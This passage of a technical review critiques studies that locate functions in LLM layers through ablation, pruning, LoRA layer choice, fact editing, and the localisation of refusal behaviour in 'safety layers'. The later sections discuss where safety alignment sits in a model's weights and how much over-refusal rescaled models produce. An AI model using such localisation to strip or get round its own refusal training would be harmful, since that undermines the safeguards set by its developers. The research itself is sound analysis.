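Their comparison of tasks has a related problem, because the scoring changed along with the task. Early layers mattered most on the commonsense and retrieval tests, which they scored by likelihood. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that they scored by generation, middle and deep layers mattered as well. In Qwen3-8B, the layers whose removal caused large drops on GSM8K included 6, 23 and 35, and the worst drops exceeded 50 percentage points. Layer 35 is the last layer, so removing it would probably spoil any long reply. On MathQA, a maths test that they scored by likelihood, removing a layer from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by at most 8 points. The importance of middle and deep layers on GSM8K may therefore be due as much to generation as to mathematics.

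### Choosing layers to prune

Engineers who want a smaller model use rankings to decide which layers to delete. In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked whether elaborate scores justified the extra effort. They deleted a quarter of the layers from four models, fine-tuned each model with LoRA to recover performance, and averaged its accuracy over eight multiple-choice tests. The Taylor score in the table multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate the effect of removing that weight.

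| Layers deleted | Vicuna-7B | Qwen1.5-7B | Gemma2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 59.7 | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| The last quarter | 49.1 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 52.7 |
| Lowest removal loss | 45.5 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| Lowest Taylor score | 29.6 | 48.7 | 50.7 | 48.0 |
| Highest input–output similarity | 39.3 | 41.9 | 49.5 | 40.8 |
| Random | 29.3 | 29.5 | 46.4 | 31.1 |

Deleting layers from the end worked better than deleting them by any ranking score in three models, and came within half a point of the best method in the fourth. Random deletion performed very poorly in three models, but scattered random layers can include the first one, so this baseline may make the rankings look better than they are.

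The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage of cutting the last quarter of the layers came from MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, CMMLU. On MMLU, the model scored 63.4% after that cut and 28.6% after deletion by Taylor score. On the other six tests the order reversed, with averages of 55.0% for the Taylor score, 53.5% for removal loss and 50.6% for cutting the last quarter. All eight tests are multiple-choice, so they provide little evidence about written answers, for which Song and colleagues found deep layers much more important.

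In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) later varied the data used to score layers. They removed seven or nine layers from three 8-billion-parameter models, using seven search methods. The simplest method ranks layers by their scores when removed individually, and the others search over sets of layers. The researchers ran each method with two calibration set-ups. One minimised perplexity on web text, and the other maximised the margin by which correct answers to commonsense questions were more likely than wrong ones.

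The perplexity set-up mostly removed an unbroken run of middle-to-late layers, while the answer-margin set-up removed more scattered ones. Here is what happened to Qwen3-8B after the simplest method removed nine layers:

| Calibration | Mean perplexity on three text collections | Mean accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Perplexity on web text | 32.4 | 54.7% |
| Answer margin on commonsense questions | 54,071 | 53.3% |

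These two pruned models differ by only 1.4 points in accuracy, even though one still predicts text tolerably and the other can't predict it at all. A layer that is essential for fluent text can look expendable if we measure only how well the model chooses between fixed answers.

The claim in Kim and colleagues' subtitle, that calibration matters more than search, is true of perplexity after pruning and well supported for the choice of layers, but it is not true of accuracy. Changing the search method moved average accuracy by up to 7.51 points, compared with at most 5.76 for changing the calibration. Kim and colleagues also changed the objective and the data together, so it is unclear which made the difference, and they ran each condition with a single random seed.

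Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, kept the measure fixed and varied the data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on four datasets (Chinese instructions, English instructions, code and dialogue) and listed, for each tuned model, the seven of its 24 layers whose ablation changed predictions most. The overlap between two datasets' lists (shared layers divided by layers in either) averaged 0.395, compared with about 0.17 for random sets of seven. Only the first three layers made all four lists. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, since repeated draws of calibration texts in four other tests gave overlaps of only 0.65 to 0.75.

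### Ranked layers against random ones in fine-tuning

LoRA users often train only some of the layers to save memory, and a useful ranking should pick better layers than random selection. Zuo and colleagues tested this by ranking layers by the effect of removing each one, measured on the target data. Henry (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, ranked layers by their activity on the target task. Islam (2026), in *AQLoRA*, ranked individual weight matrices by the share of their weights that are close to zero, a measure that needs no data.

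| Study | Amount trained | Ranked choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | 12 of 36 layers | Perplexity 12.3 | Perplexity 16.4 |
| Jazmia Henry | 8 of 36 layers | Accuracy 39.8% | Accuracy 40.7% |
| Islam | 72 of 144 matrices | Accuracy 72.4% | Accuracy 73.5% |

Choosing 12 layers to train by their removal effect gave a perplexity a quarter lower than choosing them at random. The perplexity was also 12.4% lower than with the first 12 layers and 17.8% lower than with the last 12. Training all 36 layers brought perplexity down to 5.75, far below the results with 12, so a good choice of layers had plenty of room to help. As the number of trained layers grows, the ranked and random sets share more layers, and at 36 they are identical.

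A tight budget doesn't guarantee a benefit, however. Jazmia Henry's scheduling experiment trained an even smaller share of the layers and showed no clear benefit. Its activity ranking had picked the last eight layers. The test had only three to five problems at each of six difficulty levels, so one answer changed the score by at least 3.3 points. Three training runs on so few problems could easily miss a modest advantage for either choice.

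Islam's ranking did worse than random selection even when tested on thousands of questions. It scored 1.0 and 1.1 points lower in two comparisons with half the matrices, and 0.2 and 0.5 points lower with 70% of them. The gaps at 70% are close to the variation between repeated runs, but the gaps at half are larger. The ranking did worse partly because it favoured later layers. Random sets with as many matrices in each third of the stack as the ranked set scored 0.25 points below unrestricted random selection, about a quarter of the deficit at half.

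The type of matrix probably explains much of the rest. Query and key matrices determine which tokens attention reads, and value matrices determine what it takes from them. The ranking had selected all 24 query matrices but only one of the 24 value matrices. In their own LoRA models, Zuo and colleagues traced 46% of the effect within attention to value matrices and about 27% each to query and key matrices, so a ranking that selects almost no value matrices would likely do badly.

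Removal effect does not reliably identify which layers are better to train either. Abbes and colleagues trained the top sixth and the bottom sixth of layers in a ranking separately, then compared their results on each task. When layers were ranked by removal loss, the top sixth did better on three of seven tasks in Qwen3-8B and four of seven in Llama-3.1-8B. With a random ranking, the top sixth did better on four of seven in both models. In Qwen3-14B, the most plastic layers did better in 6 of 20 comparisons, compared with 10 of 20 for the top layers of a random ranking. The advantage that Zuo and colleagues found may therefore depend on their model, their data or their use of perplexity as the score.

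The random sets also need to contain about as many weights as the ranked set. In a second experiment, Islam stored most of a model's weights in 4 bits to save memory and kept some matrices at 16 bits. The ranked set consisted of the matrices that 4-bit storage distorts most, which tend to be small. Random sets with the same number of matrices therefore kept more weights at 16 bits. In Llama-3.2-1B, they used up to 11% more memory and beat the ranked set for that reason alone.

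When both sets protected the same number of weights, the ranked set gave lower perplexity than the median random set in 11 of 15 settings (p = 0.12), with a median gap of only 0.01. In phi-1.5, accuracy after fine-tuning was 74.88% for the ranked set and 74.63% for the random one, a difference within the variation between runs.

### Fewer layers or better layers

Comparing LoRA on selected layers with LoRA on every layer varies both which layers are trained and how many. Zuo and colleagues raised the average commonsense score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 56.9% to 59.1% by training 8 selected layers instead of all 28. The advantage disappeared in larger models, where the two methods tied at 82.5% on Qwen3-8B and the selected layers scored 0.2 points lower on Qwen3-32B. Testing random sets of the same size would show whether the gain in the small models came from the ranking or from training fewer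 layers.

The same doubt applies to a larger benefit that Pang and colleagues report. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on maths, adapting only the layers with low input–output similarity. Its maths average reached 66.9%, compared with 65.8% when they adapted every layer. Its commonsense average fell from 59.1% before training to 58.1% with the selected layers adapted and 43.8% with all of them adapted. However, training fewer layers may protect older abilities regardless of which layers are trained.

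Abbes and colleagues tested forgetting while holding the number of trained layers constant. They trained either the most or the least plastic layers on one task, trained the same layers on a second task, and measured how much perplexity on the first task had grown. In five transformers, it grew 3.24-fold on average with the most plastic layers and 2.33-fold with the least plastic ones. In state-space models, it grew 2.11-fold and 2.00-fold, respectively, with no clear difference.

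Much of the transformer gap comes from Qwen3-0.6B, at 6.83 against 2.67. The other four transformers average 2.76 against 2.29. Training the least plastic layers also taught the first task less well, so there was less to forget. The result still favours training the less plastic layers, which in these transformers tend to be early and necessary. Yet the paper recommends keeping LoRA away from the necessary early layers, which its own experiment does not support.

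## From an important layer to a specialised one

A layer ranking covers one task at a time, so we cannot tell from even a stable ranking whether its top layer is specialised. Specialisation is an interaction between layer and task, meaning that removing the layer hurts one task more than we would expect from the layer's general importance and the task's general sensitivity to ablation.

### Two layers and two tasks

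Let D(i, t) be the number of points a model loses on task t when a researcher bypasses layer i. For two layers, A and B, and two tasks, maths and trivia, the interaction is

[D(A, maths) − D(A, trivia)] − [D(B, maths) − D(B, trivia)].

The table gives four invented results, in points lost.

| Pattern | A, maths | A, trivia | B, maths | B, trivia | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bottleneck | 40 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
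| Fragile task | 40 | 15 | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Single dissociation | 40 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| Double dissociation | 40 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 70 |

A shared bottleneck is a layer that both tasks need, such as the first layer, which most tasks need. If maths is the more fragile task, it loses 25 points more than trivia whichever layer is removed. A researcher who tested only layer A would see maths lose 40 points and trivia lose 15, and could easily mistake A for a maths layer. The word "dissociation" comes from neuropsychology, where researchers face the same problem when they infer a brain region's function from injuries to it.

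A full sweep on several tasks has an interaction for every layer and task:

I(i, t) = D(i, t) − (layer i's average over tasks) − (task t's average over layers) + (overall average).

For layer A on maths in the double dissociation, this gives 40 − 22.5 − 22.5 + 22.5 = 17.5. (With two layers and two tasks, it is always a quarter of the interaction in the table, apart from the sign.)

The intact model's score cancels out of the interaction, but the errors of the four ablated scores remain. On a test of 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If these errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 3.5 × √4 = 7 points, so an interaction of less than about 14 points could be due to chance.

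### Why a single dissociation is weak evidence

A single dissociation can appear when neither layer is specialised. Suppose a maths problem takes ten steps, a trivia question takes one, and a single mistake spoils the answer. Without layer A, the model gets any step wrong 10% of the time. Without layer B, it gets any step wrong 1% of the time. Both layers treat the two tasks alike, yet the losses look like this:

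| Layer removed | Maths (ten steps) | Trivia (one step) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65.1 | 10 |
| B | 9.6 | 1 |

The interaction is about 47 points, and all of it comes from the length of the maths problems.

Unequal difficulty can have the same effect. An intact model that scores 30% on a four-option test is only five points above guessing, so every layer will seem unimportant for that test. The intact model should score similarly far above chance on both tasks, and answers of similar length would also help.

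A double dissociation, in which removing layer A does more damage on maths and removing layer B does more on trivia, rules out this kind of explanation. If removing A made every step less reliable than removing B does, it would do more damage on both tasks. The two layers therefore cannot be ranked on a single scale of importance.

### What a double dissociation leaves open

A researcher who looks for a double dissociation in a full sweep will probably find something like one. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers. If every layer is equally important for both tasks and each test has 200 questions, the largest interaction among these pairs will be about 20 points by chance, or about 9 if the errors of different ablated models have a correlation of 0.8. As with the best single layer, the remedy is to choose the pair using some questions and score it on others.

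Even a real double dissociation doesn't identify a layer's function. Maths and trivia tests differ in answer length, prompt and scoring rule, and Song and colleagues' sweep results changed when only the scoring rule changed. A layer that matters for maths might be needed for any long answer, for handling numbers, or for putting the result in the position that the scoring program checks. Each of these explanations predicts a different result on a third task, such as long essays or dates.

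The pattern also does not show that the computation happens in one place. Ten layers could each do part of the computation, and removing any one of them would hurt maths and spare trivia. Later layers might also compensate for a missing layer more fully on trivia than on maths, which would hide that layer's contribution to trivia.

### Layers for mathematics in Qwen and Llama

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) make the claim of specialisation explicitly in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. They bypassed one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by setting all its weights to zero. They tested four versions of each model: the base model, an instruction-tuned one, one trained on a stronger model's answers, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

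On two maths tests, GSM8K and MATH500, accuracy dropped sharply without layer 23 in Qwen and without layers 15 and 18 in Llama, with drops reaching 60% to 80%. The tests used 1,000 questions from GSM8K and 500 from MATH500, so chance cannot explain drops this large. The same layers stood out in nearly all the versions and at all five difficulty levels of MATH500. This consistency is good evidence that the base model already depends on these layers and that further training mostly leaves the dependence in place. However, the four versions of each model share most of their history, so their results are not independent confirmations.

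The evidence for specialisation rests on one comparison task, factual recall. Nepal and colleagues found no critical layer on TriviaQA, where the largest drops were only 10% to 30%. That range presumably excludes the earliest layers, since removing them left the models unable to write coherent text. The researchers conclude that mathematical reasoning requires specialised layers and that tasks without reasoning do not.

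This is a single dissociation, and it could arise without a specialised layer because maths problems take more steps than trivia questions. Suppose a maths answer needs five correct steps and a trivia answer needs one. If removing a layer spoils 17% of steps, accuracy falls by 61% on maths and 17% on trivia. If it spoils 28%, accuracy falls by 81% and 28%. These figures match the reported ranges. If this explanation is right, layer 23 should also be among the layers whose removal hurts Qwen most on TriviaQA, and the flat profile that Nepal and colleagues describe counts somewhat against the explanation.

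The scoring differed as well. For maths, a program extracted the final answer and checked it. For TriviaQA, a reply counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it, so a damaged model could still get credit for a rambling reply.

The sample answers raise a different doubt, about the word "reasoning". One problem says that Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and asks how many hours 120 pages will take. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out 0.4 pages per minute and set up the right division, but gave 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also chose a sensible method, but gave 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96. Two examples are only weak evidence that these layers matter for arithmetic rather than reasoning. Testing the models on bare divisions and on logic problems without numbers would be an easy way to separate the two abilities.

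Nepal and colleagues also grouped the tokens of a text by the similarity of their vectors and compared the groups at each layer with those at the first layer. On a prompt of 14 maths problems with solutions, the groups changed most around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, the same regions as the critical layers. On 20 trivia questions with answers, they hardly changed. The researchers suggest this is because trivia text has less varied tokens. If so, the change reflects the variety of the text, and a varied passage that requires no reasoning might also produce it. Nepal and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory.

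So these layers are unusually important for the maths tests compared with other single layers in the middle of the same stack. It is unsettled whether they are specialised for mathematics, because nobody has compared them with a layer whose removal hurts recall but spares maths, and the study did not test bands of several layers.

### Knowing where a function is and knowing where to change it

Engineers often want to locate an ability so they can alter it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing the location helps with this, using facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J could already output correctly.

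To locate each fact they used causal tracing, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal values.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". In one example, this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the recorded feed-forward outputs in a window of five layers, and measure how far the probability recovers.

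The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

(p restored − p noisy) / (p intact − p noisy).

Next they edited the model with ROME, a method that changes one feed-forward weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They measured how close the edit brought the false answer's probability to 1, and repeated this at nine layers for 652 facts.

If facts were best edited where they are stored, edits should work better at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

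The last two figures are less dramatic than they look, because ROME succeeded almost completely at every tested layer except the last, with average scores above 96%, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt, which closely imitates the tracing procedure.

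Tracing located many facts at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at layers 4 to 9 still changed them. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They add that this would be surprising, given how much transformers depend on the order of their layers.

They explain the mismatch by noting that tracing shows where a running model carries information about the fact, while editing shows where a change in the weights can alter the output. Both results can therefore be correct. A successful edit at layer 10 is poor evidence that the function was at layer 10, unless the same edit fails elsewhere. An edit, like an ablation, needs a baseline of other positions.

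The experiments used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to larger models or to abilities such as reasoning. The reasoning grafts agree with the result only loosely. The band that helped a Llama host, layers 15 to 22, contains both layers that Nepal and colleagues found critical, but the band that helped a 7-billion-parameter Qwen host, layers 12 to 18, does not include layer 23.

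### The original claim about safety layers

The best-known claim of a specialised depth band concerns refusal. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, which they call safety alignment. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a few consecutive middle layers are crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones.

The researchers first recorded the residual stream at the last token of each request and compared pairs of requests by cosine similarity. Two normal requests stayed about equally similar through the stack. A normal and a malicious request began to move apart in the middle layers, and the gap then levelled off. To find the band's exact edges, the researchers then rescaled the weights in a candidate range and counted how many harmless but alarming questions, such as how to kill a Python process, the model refused. They extended the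 range one layer at a time and tracked how the count changed.

Baek's slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* list the resulting bands as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-chat, 6 to 11 in Gemma-2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini.

The similarity gap shows that the stream differs between malicious and normal requests, but it does not show that these layers produce refusals. The two kinds of request also differ in topic and vocabulary. Two sets of harmless questions, one about cooking and one about tax law, might separate at the same depth. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeats the comparison and calls the gap direct evidence of working safety layers, but it has the same limitation. The comparison with pretrained models is a better control, and Baek summarises it as showing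 that the layers emerge during alignment. However, alignment usually comes with other training, such as learning to follow instructions.

The second stage does intervene on the model, but extending a range layer by layer compares it only with slightly longer and shorter versions of itself, so it doesn't show how other bands of seven or nine layers would behave. The outcome is also a count of refusals, which doesn't show whether the same rescaling disturbs maths or recall just as much.

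The researchers then kept the band fixed while fine-tuning the rest of the model. According to Baek, this preserved safety much better than full fine-tuning, with similar performance on the new task. The comparison is useful for protecting a model, but by itself it does not show whether fixing a different band of the same width would have protected it too.

Other methods place the band in different layers. *Surgery* (2026) reports two results for Llama-2-7B-chat. The similarity method selects layers 6 to 14, while *Panacea* (2025) selects the first ten and describes the early and middle layers as the most important for safety. The importance of the early layers is hard to interpret, because they matter for almost everything. *SLDR* (2026) points out that some layers promote refusal and others work against it, a difference the earlier criteria ignore.

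### Repeating the search with other data

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this method and three others find the same region when the data change. The researchers reasoned that a real safety region should be a property of the model, so each method should find the same region with different sets of harmful requests.

The first stage of the safety-layer method replicated. With nine new sets of harmful requests, the similarity gap appeared at nearly the same depths in all four models. The edges from the second stage did not replicate, and Li and colleagues could not reproduce the original number of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2. When they used three sets of harmless but alarming questions, the peaks that should mark the band's upper edge fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama 2 and at layers 13, 16 and 28 in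 Llama 3. The original upper edges were layers 14 and 12, respectively.

The original code for recognising refusals was unavailable, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. Using GPT-4 might explain why their counts differ from the published ones, but it can't explain why the edge moved between question sets, because the judge was the same for all of them and agreed closely with a human. The evidence supports a recurring change in the representation of harmful requests in the middle layers, but it doesn't establish the precise bands.

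The other three methods select individual weights or neurons, not layers. Across the ten datasets, most overlaps (shared parts divided by parts in any set) were between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was 0.01. Li and colleagues call this low to moderate, but ten random sets of 1% of the weights would share almost nothing, so 0.29 for sets of that size is far above chance. The regions found with different datasets seem to share a core but differ at the boundary. A fairer comparison would use the overlaps between regions for ten sets of ordinary questions, which would show whether safety is any less stable than other abilities.

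When Li and colleagues removed the parts that also mattered for ordinary requests, agreement for one neuron-based method in Llama-2-7B-chat fell from 0.62 to 0.16, so much of the stable region had been important in general. This result is more relevant to specialisation, and the test is a rough version of the layer-by-task comparison, applied to neurons. Li and colleagues cite a related study by Ponkshe and colleagues, who looked for directions in weight space that affect safety alone and found that the directions that alignment creates amplify safe and useful behaviour equally.

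They also note that freezing a safety region during later training protects the model according to two studies, but not according to a third. This disagreement is not very surprising given Hase and colleagues' result, since a region's importance in the finished model need not determine where later training will alter the model's behaviour.

None of this work compares a band with random bands of equal width. Li and colleagues tested agreement between datasets, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that the chosen layers matter more than others.

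### Transplanting blocks of four layers

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested blocks of equal width. They grafted weights from a safety-aligned model into a matched model without safety alignment and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. They used two pairs of models, one with the 28-layer Qwen design and one with the 32-layer Llama design. For each pair, they tested 30 requests that the aligned model refused and the other model answered.

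Copying all the feed-forward weights transferred much more refusal than copying all the attention weights. Zong and colleagues therefore divided the feed-forward networks into blocks of four layers and copied one block at a time. The table shows the number of refusals out of 30.

| Pair and test | 0–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12–15 | 16–19 | 20–23 | 24–27 | 28–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – |
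| Qwen, SGXSTest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They then built larger sets greedily, adding the block that helped most at each step. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which they present as consistent evidence of a concentration at this depth.

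Six out of six is weaker evidence than it sounds. The first step of each search only picks the best single block, and two of the six rows are ties, including one in which every block scored zero. Zong and colleagues broke ties by counting other safe answers that were not refusals. In the remaining four rows, the winner led by a single refusal. The three tests for each pair also use the same hybrids, so they are not independent. If position made no difference, the Llama pair would have about a one in eight chance of favouring the same block as the Qwen pair.

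In a larger test of the Qwen pair, with 100 requests, layers 8 to 11 again ranked first, with 13 refusals. Layers 20 to 23 had 11, and the other blocks had between 4 and 8. A difference of two in 100 could easily be chance. Layers 8 to 11 also had a modest share of the total effect. They make up a seventh of the stack, and their 13 refusals are about a fifth of the 61 produced by copying all the feed-forward weights.

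Results from larger transplants also do not fit an effect concentrated in layers 8 to 11. In the same test, copying the first half of the Qwen stack, which includes those layers, gave 24 refusals, while copying the second half gave 44. In the Llama pair, the first half did better, with 18 refusals against none on TwinPrompt and 10 against none on AdvBench. The two models seem to differ more in which depths matter than the block results suggest. By contrast, copying feed-forward weights gave many more refusals than copying attention weights in both pairs. On the 100 requests, the counts were 61 and 8.

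The grid covers every layer, so it is a better baseline than a few random blocks, but it includes only 7 of the 25 possible four-layer blocks in the Qwen pair and 8 of the 29 in the Llama pair. A block outside the grid, such as layers 10 to 13, might have beaten every block in it.

For comparison, Zong and colleagues counted refusals of harmless requests. Copying all the feed-forward weights made the Qwen hybrid refuse 33 of 100 of these requests, whereas copying any single block caused at most one refusal. Layers 8 to 11 were therefore no more selective than the others. All four benchmarks concern refusal, so they cannot show whether the transplanted block also affects performance on maths or recall.

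### Training adapters at three depths

Of these studies, Xue and Mirzasoleiman's *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compares the widest range of tasks. They wanted to teach a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests without making it worse at reasoning. In a 48-layer Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, they trained small LoRA corrections in 16 layers at a time (5 to 20, 17 to 32 or 25 to 40), then measured the model's safety and its performance on maths, science and two programming tests.

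The middle band gave the best trade-off on all four reasoning tests. It matched training every layer on maths and science and scored slightly lower on programming. The bands have equal width, so the number of trained layers cannot explain the difference. None of them includes the first layer, which removes another common confound.

Three positions are few, however, because a 16-layer band can take 33 positions in a 48-layer stack. The middle band also shares four layers with the early band and eight with the late one, so the comparison cannot show which of its layers helped. Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared each band's best combinations of safety and reasoning over ten rounds of training. If they picked the best rounds using the same tests they report, one band could have scored slightly better by chance.

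They connect the result to earlier findings that directions related to refusal are most prominent in the middle layers. The trade-off has another possible cause. Training the early or late layers might teach refusal just as well but harm reasoning more. In that case, the middle would be the best place to add refusal, wherever the model's existing refusal behaviour comes from. Plotting safety and reasoning separately for each band, after the same amount of training, would help distinguish these explanations.
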